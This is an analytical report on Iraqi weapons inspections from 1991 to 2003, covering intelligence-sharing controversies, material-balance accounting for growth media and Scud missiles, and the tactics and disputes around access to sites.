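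Early nuclear inspections in Iraq barely separated inspectors from intelligence services. Almost all the American inspectors came from intelligence units of the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Western intelligence officers at a "Gateway" office in Bahrain briefed teams before they entered Iraq and debriefed them afterwards. Some American and British inspectors received much more detail than their colleagues. Kelley, who was on loan from Los Alamos, one of those laboratories, says that the American deputy leaders from 1992 onwards all belonged to the US intelligence community.

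The United States had at first offered an even larger contribution, its Nuclear Emergency Search Team, with several hundred people on call. The offer came to nothing, partly because of the expense and partly because nobody would have seen an all-American team as international.

Hatt accepts that intelligence analysts will keep informal ties with their old employers, and thinks these ties can bring in useful material. He advises the inspectorate to pay its analysts' salaries so they know whom they work for, and says its leaders should allow for any remaining national loyalties. He adds that an inspectorate can rely less on foreign agencies by gathering its own information, including from defectors and whistle-blowers in the inspected country.

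### The espionage allegations

Iraq had long claimed that UNSCOM was a cover for spying, and it barred American inspectors for a time. On 6 January 1999, about three weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq, two American newspapers reported that Washington had used UNSCOM to obtain information on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the newspapers relied on sources in the office of the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and claimed that the information had helped the United States choose targets for the strikes. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) records Annan's objection to "so-called confidants" who had said he was convinced that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence.

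The American government soon confirmed part of the story, admitting that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. UNSCOM wanted the messages because the same services guarded both the president and the hidden weapons material, so their radio traffic might reveal where Iraq was moving the material. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), inspectors carried commercial scanners in 1996 and 1997, and the recordings went by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts that concerned weapons and kept the rest. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials describe the intelligence they received as a byproduct of the inspectors' work.

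Control of the eavesdropping was in dispute. Scott Ritter, an inspector who resigned in August 1998, told the Boston Globe that the United States had taken over the system that year and was returning none of the results. Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekeus, denied letting the United States take charge. Ritter's claim is also hard to reconcile with the official account that anything relevant was shared.

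A more damaging allegation followed on 2 March, when Gellman (1999) reported a separate operation that American officials had hidden from both Ekeus and Butler. Inspectors used to drive out to collect tapes from UNSCOM's video cameras at distant sites, but from March 1996 the cameras sent pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman's sources said the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and had concealed antennas inside them to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave links. Those links run in narrow beams between hilltops and are difficult to intercept from aircraft or satellites. The traffic was valuable to American military planners but of no use to UNSCOM.

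Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents describing the classified operation. Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians constantly dismantled the stations and should have noticed an extra antenna. In January a senior American official had told reporters that everyone the government placed on UNSCOM "worked for UNSCOM", though he acknowledged that they were debriefed afterwards. Asked about the antennas, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. Gellman's account is probably right, given its detail, but the government had not confirmed it.

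Officials continued to deny that they had used inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. CBS News quotes an administration spokesman as saying that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had served that purpose. That statement would not cover the hidden antennas, since their purpose was not to support UNSCOM.

Kelley holds UNSCOM partly responsible. He writes that its New York office let some missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to the mandate, and that this damaged UNSCOM's reputation beyond repair. His charge goes further than the American admission, which concerned devices for finding hidden weapons, and he cites an interview with Ritter that he calls biased. He had also served on the IAEA's separate team, and he compares its conduct favourably with UNSCOM's.

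American officials told Gellman that they had weighed the risk of discrediting international arms control and thought discovery unlikely. Yet according to his sources, an Iranian agent in Baghdad had already guessed from encrypted transmissions that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. The British intercepted the agent's message and asked Washington for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

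A UN review panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim responded to the scandal in 1999. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and using monitoring only to carry out the Council's resolutions. A UN contract gives an honest official more protection, though it cannot stop someone from secretly working for an intelligence service. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the relay system, because the engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel, which it could not have done to a UN employee.

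### UNMOVIC's one-way rule

UNMOVIC decided that governments could give it intelligence but would get none in return. Only the executive chairman and one office could receive such material. The office's staff could ask a government to clarify a report and indicate what subjects interested them, but they accepted only information relevant to UNMOVIC's mandate.

This rule made it harder for Iraq or anyone else to describe the inspectors as an intelligence-collection service. It also removed much of governments' incentive to help, and UNMOVIC's reviewers concede that it may have discouraged some governments from sharing information. They cannot say how much information the inspectors missed, or how much of it governments withheld because they feared leaks rather than because of the rule. Private companies also held back information.

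The IAEA's inspectors also received little useful intelligence in 2002. Kelley recalls that much of the American material was ten years old and concerned questions the inspectors had already settled. Only one other government, he says, provided substantial intelligence. He blames the Bush administration's dislike of international cooperation and the inexperience of its new Iraq analysts. UNMOVIC's rule was therefore probably only one reason for the shortage of good intelligence.

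The rule could not prevent governments from intercepting the inspectors' communications. One government had supplied the inspectors' encryption, and UNMOVIC's reviewers acknowledge that some countries could probably have broken it. The inspectors' priority was to keep Iraq from learning which site they would visit next, and a purpose-built UN system would have been expensive and not necessarily safer.

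### Weapon designs and other secrets

Some of what inspectors find is too dangerous to show to most of their colleagues. An inspector who studies a nuclear bomb design learns how to build one, so Kelley argues that only nationals of the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers should examine such designs. He wants a standby group of these nationals, already cleared by their governments.

In December 2003 Libya revealed that it had obtained drawings of a nuclear device from Pakistan. Two weapon engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, had one day to examine them. They worked out what machine tools and explosives Libya would need to make the parts, then looked for these in its factories. Secrecy rules prevented the engineers from telling the public whether the design was accurate. The IAEA refused to keep the drawings because it had no secure way to store them. They went to the United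 States and Britain, although they remain the agency's property.

Other governments had to take the two engineers' conclusions largely on trust, soon after American claims about Iraq's weapons had proved false. The inspectors came from two nuclear powers that had disagreed over the invasion of Iraq, which offered some reassurance but did not let anyone else check the work.

Governments with secure facilities can also be careless. The IAEA never shared Iraq's full nuclear declaration with anyone beyond the five permanent members of the Security Council, because parts of it could help someone build a bomb. After the invasion, a US Army office put unredacted portions of a 1996 draft on a public website, and the IAEA had to ask for their removal.

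Kelley is just as critical of how the inspectors protected information. Some showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs to speed up a discussion. Others showed them American site maps, on which the buildings had arbitrary numbers. The Iraqis began using those numbers in their answers. When documents with Iraq's own numbering turned up, the Iraqis refused to explain how the two systems matched, and inspectors spent much effort trying to work out which building a document referred to.

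In 1995, UNSCOM took a contract interpreter to its interview with the defector Hussein Kamel, who ordered the interpreter out of the room, saying "He works for me!" Kelley recommends handling information to the standard of classified government work and vetting the people who see it. The UN has few means of vetting people itself, and in Libya the two engineers' home governments had vetted them. An inspectorate that follows Kelley's advice will need governments to vet some of its staff, even if it pays all their salaries.

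## Testing a state's declaration

Inspectors test a declaration in stages. They obtain a full account from the state, check that its parts are consistent and compare it with foreign suppliers' records. They then draw up a material balance, which compares what the state acquired with what it used, destroyed, lost or still holds, and investigate whatever the balance leaves unexplained. UNSCOM called this balance the cornerstone of its missile verification in its last full accounting, part of the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999).

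### Declarations and suppliers' records

The Security Council required Iraq to disclose everything and UNSCOM to verify what Iraq disclosed. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof, insisting that UNSCOM certify it as disarmed unless inspectors could show that it had kept something. UNSCOM objected that Iraq controlled the most important information, so reversing the burden would make serious errors likely.

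Iraq's first declarations, in April 1991, were deliberately incomplete. According to the Arms Control Association, officials had decided to report only their least modern weapons and to keep their documents and production capacity secret. Iraq titled later versions "full, final and complete disclosure" and revised those several times too. In May 1997 UNSCOM sent Iraq a format for correcting its biological disclosure and identified every deficiency in it. Iraq's next version, that September, contained essentially the same information as before.

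Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, uses the term "cheat and retreat" in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* for Iraqi officials' practice of working out how much the inspectors knew and then admitting that much. Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. This agreement was weak confirmation of either, because Iraq may have based its declarations on what it thought foreign governments believed.

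Some of the vagueness may have been genuine. In November 1993, UNSCOM suggested that Iraqi officials hold "brainstorming seminars" to improve their imprecise account of chemical imports, and Iraq agreed (United Nations, 1994).

Even a false declaration gives inspectors something to check for consistency. Iraq at first said that only 10 scientists had worked on its biological programme, which it described as defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that the declared programme had senior officials and technicians but hardly any middle managers, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. Iraq also said that Al Hakam, a desert factory southwest of Baghdad, made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. But the factory's spray drier could produce particles too fine to settle on crops and the right size to stay in the air and reach people's lungs.

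An inconsistency could also mean that Iraq had declared too much. Iraq claimed to have made 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, but UNSCOM's experts thought this impossible with the staff and equipment it had declared. Either Iraq had left out some equipment or it had exaggerated its output.

Suppliers' records are more useful than the inspected state's own because the state did not write them. UNSCOM sent Iraq's initial declarations to about 60 governments for comment and asked supplier countries what their companies had sold. Some answered fully, but UNSCOM was still waiting for others in January 1999.

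### Bacterial growth medium

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM reviewed all its biological information in autumn 1994 and tried to account for the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. The review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicions about Al Hakam, and inspectors went on to interview more than 50 Iraqis.

*New Era Threat*, an article on Iraq's biological weapons, describes the breakthrough, which was the discovery that an import agency had bought 39 tons of growth medium for the health ministry in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq said hospitals needed it to diagnose disease, but hospital laboratories use medium in small amounts and have little use for a 100-kilogram drum. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's small biotechnology industry had no civilian use for such quantities.

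*Unveiling the horrors* (Down To Earth, 1995) reports that the whereabouts of 17 tonnes of medium were in question by July 1995. Kimadia, Iraq's state medical supply company, had produced papers purporting to show that it sent the missing medium to hospitals in outlying regions, where there had been riots and nobody could now trace it. Inspectors proved that the papers were forgeries. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* notes that the evidence emerged in March 1995, when at least two members of the Security Council had begun pressing to lift the sanctions. It persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

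UNSCOM told the Council in April that there was a high risk that Iraq had used the missing medium to make biological warfare agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted making such agents but denied putting them into weapons. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's October report, shows that Iraq was also bargaining. In May its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to address the biological issue if the inspectors declared the other weapons files closed. Iraq chose when to confess, but UNSCOM's accounting of the medium had left it without a believable civilian explanation and with little hope of relief from sanctions until it gave a better one.

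After the admission, UNSCOM tried to find out how much agent Iraq had made. The table gives, in kilograms, Iraq's 1997 figures for the four main types of medium and UNSCOM's minimum estimate of the amount unaccounted for.

| Medium | Acquired | Used to make agents | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | UNSCOM's minimum unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
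| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures balance almost to the kilogram, which is suspicious given how few records it produced. Iraq acknowledged that it had calculated its use of growth medium from the amount of agent it thought it had made, which was itself largely an estimate. Its figures for the amounts left in 1991 seem to come from an inventory made four years later.

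UNSCOM started instead from all the imports it knew about, which came to at least 600 kilograms more than Iraq had declared. It subtracted the amounts that inspectors had destroyed in 1996 and the amounts that Iraq said it had used or lost, unless it had reason to disbelieve Iraq's figures.

Iraq declared 1,500 kilograms of peptone, for example, and UNSCOM knew of several smaller orders, including one for 100 kilograms, so the total was at least 1,600. Iraq said that it had used 45 kilograms to grow *Clostridium perfringens*, which causes gas gangrene. Inspectors had destroyed an estimated 200 to 470 kilograms, depending on what they assumed about opened and mislabelled containers. The higher estimate leaves 1,085 kilograms unaccounted for (1,600 − 45 − 470), which is close to UNSCOM's published minimum, and the lower one leaves 1,355.

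The calculation leaves out Iraq's claim that thieves had taken about 700 kilograms of medium. Iraq said it had moved the medium from Al Hakam to a school about 30 kilometres away in January 1991, during the war, and that somebody had then broken in. Nobody had investigated the reported theft, and Iraqi officials could not remember what was missing. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any medium.

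The size of a gap is a poor guide to its importance. The missing yeast extract was about 7% of declared purchases, but it was enough to make 26,000 litres of anthrax spores, more than three times what Iraq had declared. The missing casein would have added only 6% to the declared botulinum toxin. These are amounts Iraq could have made with the missing growth media, and UNSCOM had no information on whether it had made any.

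### A missile balance that nearly closed

Iraq's imported Scud missiles were far easier to count. One supplier had sold Iraq all 819 and gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the engines' serial numbers. UNSCOM's final balance was as follows.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by independent sources |
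| Tests and experiments, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by independent sources |
| Fired in the 1991 war | 93 | Iraqi documents, with nearly all firings independently confirmed |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | 48 | Inspectors saw it |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq in 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and remains of 83 engines |

In November 1997 UNSCOM's commissioners declared themselves satisfied that they had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819. The missiles suited the method because each was a large object with numbered parts, and its engine left metal that inspectors could dig up years later. (AI chips, which would also need counting, are much smaller.)

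UNSCOM had already reported in April 1995, in an earlier *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1995), that it had accounted for all 819 missiles. Iraq had said in 1992 that it had secretly destroyed 89 of them. By October 1995, UNSCOM's analysis and new Iraqi admissions had reduced that number to 83, before the later balance settled on 85. Iraq had inflated the number to hide that it was building its own engines. A total can evidently add up and still contain a false entry, and UNSCOM found this one only by checking the destruction itself.

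UNSCOM also drew up balances for items that went with the missiles. Iraq claimed to have destroyed more than 500 tonnes of fuel and oxidiser but produced no record of it. These propellants worked only in the prohibited missiles, so Iraq would have had little reason to keep them unless it had kept missiles too. Inspectors found no remains of about 50 conventional warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, or of seven missiles that Iraq had built itself. Iraq said the seven were for training but provided no documents to support this. UNSCOM had accounted for almost all the imported missiles but could not rule out a small force of Iraqi-built ones.

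### The secret destruction of 1991

According to the Iraqi account in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), in early July 1991 Hussein Kamel ordered the destruction of weapons and related items, and Iraqi units then destroyed missiles, filled bombs and warheads, and bulk chemical and biological agents without telling the inspectors who were supposed to supervise. Iraq admitted part of this in March 1992. It said it had wanted to remove items that would complicate and prolong its dealings with UNSCOM.

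Iraqi soldiers had blown up weapons in the desert and foundries had melted down components, so UNSCOM spent much of 1996 to 1998 excavating the sites and counting fragments. It identified remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 chemical and biological missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, which broadly supported Iraq's total. Liquids were harder to verify because contaminated soil does not show how many litres Iraq had poured onto it.

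Some weapons had broken up too thoroughly for inspectors to count. Iraq said it had made 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs, which could carry chemical or biological agents, but UNSCOM could not account for about 500 of those Iraq claimed to have destroyed. UNSCOM therefore asked for records of the bombs' parachute tail sections. Every complete bomb needed one, so the number of tail sections would set an upper limit on the number of complete bombs.

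Iraq also used the real destruction to hide items it had kept. In 1996 it admitted having held back its most important missile-engine parts and tools from the 1991 destruction, and said it had also destroyed these secretly, between March and May 1992. That may have been true, but by then Iraq had given several false accounts and had again destroyed the best evidence for the latest one. It was also still adjusting its statements to fit the inspectors' results. After laboratories found anthrax traces on more warhead fragments than its declaration could account for, Iraq raised the number of anthrax warheads from five to 16 without producing supporting documents.

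Errors about earlier years could also undermine a balance. In July 1998 an inspector found a document on Iraq's use of chemical munitions in the 1980s, but Iraqi officials took it away. Its figures suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. If so, Iraq had started 1991 with thousands more bombs than UNSCOM had assumed in its balance.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

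Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and reached Jordan the next day. Iraq had been threatening to end cooperation on 31 August unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Within a week, Iraq withdrew the ultimatum and invited the inspectors back. Its officials blamed Kamel for hiding information and claimed he had ordered technical staff to keep it even from Tariq Aziz.

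On 17 August Iraq admitted for the first time that it had filled weapons with biological agents, 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads in all. Over the following weeks it acknowledged that it had built and tested missile engines and had made far more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared that spring.

On 20 August UNSCOM took possession of more than a million pages of documents, along with photographs and videotapes, that had been at Kamel's chicken farm. Only about 200 of the documents concerned biology, and many of those were reprints from foreign journals. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had handed over selected categories of documents and kept others. Blaming Kamel allowed the government to release papers without admitting that it had lied, but it does not explain why the government released so little on biology.

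Iraq issued new declarations on all its weapons programmes, and UNSCOM had to withdraw some of its earlier favourable conclusions, which had generally relied on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on, UNSCOM wanted documents or physical evidence, and it re-examined every claim of secret destruction. It had already uncovered the biological programme without a defector's help by accounting for Iraq's growth medium, but this had not revealed the filled weapons.

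### When a gap means hidden stock

A gap in a material balance may mean that the state has hidden something, but it can also come from lost records or poor measurement. How suspicious the gap is depends on how likely it would be if the state had hidden nothing. UNSCOM's balance would have shown peptone missing whether Iraq had hidden it or workers at Al Hakam had burnt it without weighing it. Inspectors confirmed in 1995 that somebody had burnt and buried growth medium beside the factory, but not how much.

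The gap that UNSCOM found in early 1995 was therefore much better evidence than the gaps it reported in 1999. It was very large and had no plausible civilian explanation, and Iraq had forged papers to cover it. By 1999 Iraq had admitted the programme, the known remainder was about two tonnes, and much of the calculation depended on estimates. The 80 kilograms of missing thioglycollate broth, about 1% of purchases, could easily have been an error. Peptone looked worse because the story of the theft was probably false. But UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had chosen the figure for lost peptone to make the balance come to zero, and an official with no records and orders to produce a complete account might invent a theft just to do that.

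Old chemical stocks could still be dangerous. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent shortly after the 1991 war, and that the agent would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells and found in April 1998 that the agent in them was still 94% to 97% pure.

Iraq was also to blame for much of the inspectors' distrust. It repeatedly said that documents did not exist and then produced them, or inspectors found them, so UNSCOM had good reason to keep asking. But UNMOVIC's reviewers describe proving a negative as often a "mission impossible", and write that after so many false statements, Iraq could hardly produce evidence that would remove all doubt. It seems right to require the state to supply proof, since only the state has the records. But if it fails to do so, that is a reason to investigate and monitor further, and does not show that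 weapons exist.

In March 2003 UNMOVIC tried to limit what Iraq had to resolve by grouping about 100 unresolved questions into 29 clusters and suggesting what Iraq could do about each. It did this partly so that nobody could keep raising the standard of proof. It acknowledged that it was often hard to list every way to settle a question, and thought stronger monitoring might compensate where no satisfactory answer was available. Monitoring can give confidence that a factory is not making new agent, though it is less likely to reveal an old stock in a warehouse.

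Later evidence suggests that much of what Iraq declared after 1995 was accurate. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* records that Iraq provided considerable information about its biological programme in those years, and UNMOVIC's reviewers concluded with hindsight that the inspections had largely achieved disarmament. Iraq's claim to have no weapons left was therefore probably closer to the truth than inspectors could establish at the time, even though its figures for growth medium were unreliable. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the invasion, suspected that Iraq meant to resume biological weapons work, but found no direct evidence that it had used the growth medium it learned to make in the 1990s to produce anthrax after 1991.

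### South Africa and Libya

South Africa had also disposed of its weapons before it invited the IAEA in. It had secretly dismantled seven nuclear devices by 1991 and destroyed most of the records. Kelley reports that verifying the nuclear material was complicated but within the usual competence of the IAEA's accountants. They lacked the expertise to confirm how South Africa had designed, built and dismantled the devices, so a few specialists had to work that out through cooperative visits and analysis.

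The IAEA accepted South Africa's account even though, like Iraq's, it rested on incomplete evidence. South Africa's willingness to disarm helped, and so did better physical evidence. South Africa still had large amounts of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could measure and compare with what its plants had produced. Iraq had destroyed much of the material that UNSCOM most needed to measure.

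When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, the bomb drawings surprised Western intelligence agencies, even though the agencies had followed Libya's dealings with the Pakistani-led network that supplied the drawings. But Libya's cooperation did not earn it the same trust as South Africa's. South Africa kept its enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards, while the United States removed from Libya even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment.

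Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is that states should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. A government that has decided to disarm would do better to lock up its weapons, keep the production records and let inspectors count everything before the destruction begins, even if fear of theft or a change of leadership makes it want the weapons gone quickly.

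## Entering sites and finding what was not declared

A material balance can show that something is missing, but not where it is. To find hidden equipment, papers or stocks, inspectors had to reach places that Iraq had not prepared for them. They relied mainly on no-notice inspections, in which the host is not supposed to learn which site the inspectors have chosen until they arrive.

### A no-notice inspection, step by step

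The search for undeclared sites began in New York, where UNSCOM's Information Assessment Unit compared earlier inspection reports with aerial photographs, suppliers' records and tips from governments. Tucker writes that by 1996 the unit was identifying most of the suspect sites itself. Outside tips were often stale, because weeks or months could pass before a photograph or a defector's story reached the inspectors. Some were wrong. Kelley recalls that French military divers once searched the Tigris for the water intakes of a reactor supposedly hidden beneath a housing complex, and found nothing.

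The team then gathered in Bahrain for a briefing and studied a site map drawn from overhead photographs. In Iraq the inspectors drove themselves, did not have to declare their destination and often took a roundabout route, though Iraqi cars followed them. Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice for helicopter flights to distant sites. Teams disguised the target by declaring a large block of airspace, but Iraq could then start moving anything hidden inside that block.

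The early surprise inspections were very productive, but after 1992 teams repeatedly raided suspected sites and found nothing. Tucker attributes this largely to Iraqi surveillance, since some buildings looked as though the staff had been expecting the inspectors. UNSCOM responded by using radio call signs instead of names, restricting the circulation of its reports and setting up secure rooms in Baghdad and New York. Iraq had also destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991, so many of the raids would probably have found nothing even if the plans had stayed secret.

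On arrival, inspectors told the workers to stay until the search was over, and helicopters hovered above the perimeter to watch for anyone removing equipment. The hosts could still delay the search. At Salman Pak, a biological research site, soldiers put live munitions and a radioactive source in bunkers that inspectors were about to enter, so the team had to wait for a nuclear expert. When inspectors wanted to dig up a field nearby, clergymen spent two hours pleading with them not to, saying it was a burial ground. The team dug anyway and found nothing incriminating.

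Iraqi officials might also claim to have lost the key to a room. Duelfer explains that the Security Council could deal only with major breaches, so Iraq learned to keep each obstruction too small to provoke a response.

Inspectors' assumptions could mislead them during a search. At Al Hakam, which later proved to be Iraq's main factory for biological agents, they noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak economic case for the animal feed it supposedly made. Many still concluded that nobody could have produced dangerous microbes there because the plant lacked the containment that Western laboratories use to protect their workers, but Iraq had been willing to risk working without it.

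Teams could then lose evidence through poor record-keeping. UNSCOM at first took professional photographers, but later teams relied on inspectors with little training, and UNMOVIC's reviewers found many of their pictures blurred or unlabelled. UNSCOM's visiting teams often had only a day or two in Bahrain to write their final report before they dispersed. Some reports omitted incidents, although the inspectors' motto was "If it is not written down, it did not happen". Others became separated from laboratory results that arrived later.

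### The calutron convoy of June 1991

The second IAEA team reached Iraq in June 1991 looking for disc-shaped magnets that Iraqis had dug up near Tuwaitha. American analysts had not been able to interpret photographs of them, but a human source helped the team recognise the objects as parts of calutrons, which enrich uranium electromagnetically. A calutron sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. Uranium-235 atoms, the isotope needed for a bomb, are slightly lighter than the rest, so they follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector.

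Nearly all American photo-interpreters were unfamiliar with this old method. Iraq had also disguised its work. It bought the magnets, 4.5 metres across, as rough castings from a European foundry and finished them in Iraq. It supplied electricity to its main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, through an underground cable, and built no security fence there because the plant stood inside a large military zone.

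According to Tucker, Iraq moved the magnets on flatbed trucks from Tuwaitha to a barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors glimpsed the loads on the way, but Iraq refused to let them into the barracks. By the time it relented, the trucks had gone.

American satellites helped track the equipment to a military transport depot at Fallujah, and UNSCOM's headquarters in New York sent the location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived on 28 June just as the trucks were leaving. They followed the convoy and photographed the equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

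The pictures were valuable because Iraq had cover stories for its nuclear sites. It said that Tarmiya was a station for testing transformers, and that the first calutrons inspectors saw were mass spectrometers, which are laboratory instruments. These stories became much harder to believe after soldiers opened fire to keep inspectors away from the equipment. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme on 7 July.

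The Security Council sent Ekeus and Blix to Baghdad. In August, Resolution 707 declared Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire terms, implying that the war might resume. Tucker thinks Iraq's intimidation backfired by making the inspectors more determined. Duelfer emphasises that Iraq learned it could block a team and receive only a strongly worded resolution while American troops were leaving the region. Both seem right, since Iraq lost the secret it was trying to protect but also learned that obstruction would not necessarily bring an attack.

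### The document standoff of September 1991

Three months later, Kelley writes, inspectors raided two office buildings that American intelligence had identified, looking for documents. About 90% of the inspectors were American, and many read Arabic so that they could decide quickly which of thousands of pages to take. They arrived before dawn. At the first building, Iraq refused to let them keep the documents they had seized. The next day they searched the second building, and the inspectors refused to give the documents back.

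Iraqi soldiers then held the inspectors in the car park and said they could leave once they surrendered the documents and microfilm. The standoff began on 24 September, and after four days Iraq let the inspectors leave with everything they had taken.

The most important finds were two progress reports in Arabic that explicitly described the nuclear weapons programme. A searcher recognised them, and the team quickly smuggled them out of the country. Kelley says they were central to inspections for years afterwards. The calutrons had proved that Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, and the reports showed that it was also working on a bomb.

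The inspectors succeeded in September because they already had the papers when Iraq reacted. In July 1992, a tip about missile documents led a team to the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for 17 days, which left ample time to remove any documents. It gave way only when the Council threatened military action.

### How access narrowed in 1996 and 1998

Major standoffs resumed in March 1996, when Iraq detained a 43-member missile team five times in ten days. At the Irrigation Ministry, the inspectors camped outside for 18 hours, photographing everyone who came and went, until Ekeus and Tariq Aziz agreed to let some of them in. An incinerator was burning inside. Iraq's ambassador to the UN said that every building has smoke coming out of it. According to Tucker, Duelfer conceded that any incriminating papers had probably been lost.

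In June Iraq declared five Republican Guard bases off limits, saying that searches would threaten its national security. Its troops aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM helicopters over the bases. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) records that the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1060 on 12 June, insisting on immediate and unrestricted access. Ten days later Ekeus and Aziz settled on a joint statement, and Iraq agreed to open all five bases.

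In return, Ekeus accepted a special procedure for any site that Iraq called sensitive. Iraq promised immediate access, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Inspectors could surround a sensitive site on arrival, but they had to wait for a senior Iraqi official to escort at most four of them inside.

Iraq had some reason to be worried. The Republican Guard protected the regime, so anyone who searched its bases would learn something about its defences. The United States openly wanted Saddam Hussein gone, and some inspectors were carrying eavesdropping equipment. UNMOVIC's reviewers accept that Iraq's protests appeared, at least superficially, to reflect some legitimate concerns. But UNSCOM suspected the president's guards of hiding weapons material, so the new procedure slowed inspectors at the places they most wanted to see.

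The next dispute concerned the president's compounds. UNSCOM was convinced that decisions about banned weapons were made at presidential level, and expected to find records of them in the compounds. When inspectors tried to enter places such as the presidential secretary's office, Iraq blocked them and scoffed at the idea that Saddam Hussein kept weapons in his offices. UNSCOM had not claimed that he did, and was looking for documents.

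On 23 February 1998 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, signed a memorandum with Aziz in Baghdad. Iraq again promised unrestricted access to the whole country, but eight presidential sites had their own procedure. A special group of UNSCOM and IAEA experts, accompanied by senior diplomats, would inspect them. Annan would appoint the diplomats and the head of the group. The memorandum allowed repeat visits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, the Council endorsed it in Resolution 1154 and threatened the "severest consequences" if Iraq violated its obligations on access.

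Both agreements opened sites that Iraq had closed and that the Council had shown little willingness to open by force. They harmed some searches more than others. Four inspectors who have surrounded a barracks can still find a missile launcher after a delay, because nobody can burn it or carry it past them unnoticed, but documents are far easier to destroy. The 1998 agreement was worse for document searches because it identified the sites in advance and Iraq received notice of the visits.

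Duelfer objects mainly to the loss of authority. The Council had meant Iraq to prove its case to the inspectors, but Annan's mediation treated the two sides as equal parties to a dispute. Annan also discussed a "comprehensive review" in which outsiders would evaluate Iraq's compliance, which implied that he did not trust the inspectors' judgement. Duelfer had a stake in this argument as a senior UNSCOM official, and he does not explain how else Annan could have got inspectors into the compounds without military action. Even so, the agreements seem to have preserved the right of entry while giving up much of its value for finding documents.

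### What the search tools could show

Overhead photographs show a site's layout and dimensions, and a series of them may show new construction or unusual traffic. They do not show what people are doing under a roof. From September 1991, the United States flew a U-2 high-altitude surveillance aircraft over places that UNSCOM selected, and UNSCOM's analysts kept the developed film. American satellite photographs were harder to use because inspectors could look at them but not keep them for later comparison.

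Documents can reveal names, quantities and intentions that photographs cannot. Inspectors in Iraq first had to authenticate them, because Iraq supplied forgeries, and translate them, though two translators often read the same page differently. UNMOVIC's reviewers think inspectors are unlikely to uncover a concealed programme from documents alone, and doubt that any search is fast enough to stop a host from destroying the documents. Records held abroad are harder for the host to destroy. More than 200 foreign suppliers had provided important goods for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the transactions.

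Interviews helped inspectors find gaps in a declaration and sometimes led an official to reveal something unintentionally. UNMOVIC's reviewers criticized how their colleagues conducted them. Many inspectors asked vague questions, hoping for a revealing answer, and some tapes were unintelligible. When interviewers compared notes, they found that they had understood the same conversation very differently. They also tended to treat imprecise remarks like court testimony, even though the interpreter might have introduced the imprecision. Iraqi witnesses could suffer for a careless answer, which limited how hard a responsible inspector could press them.

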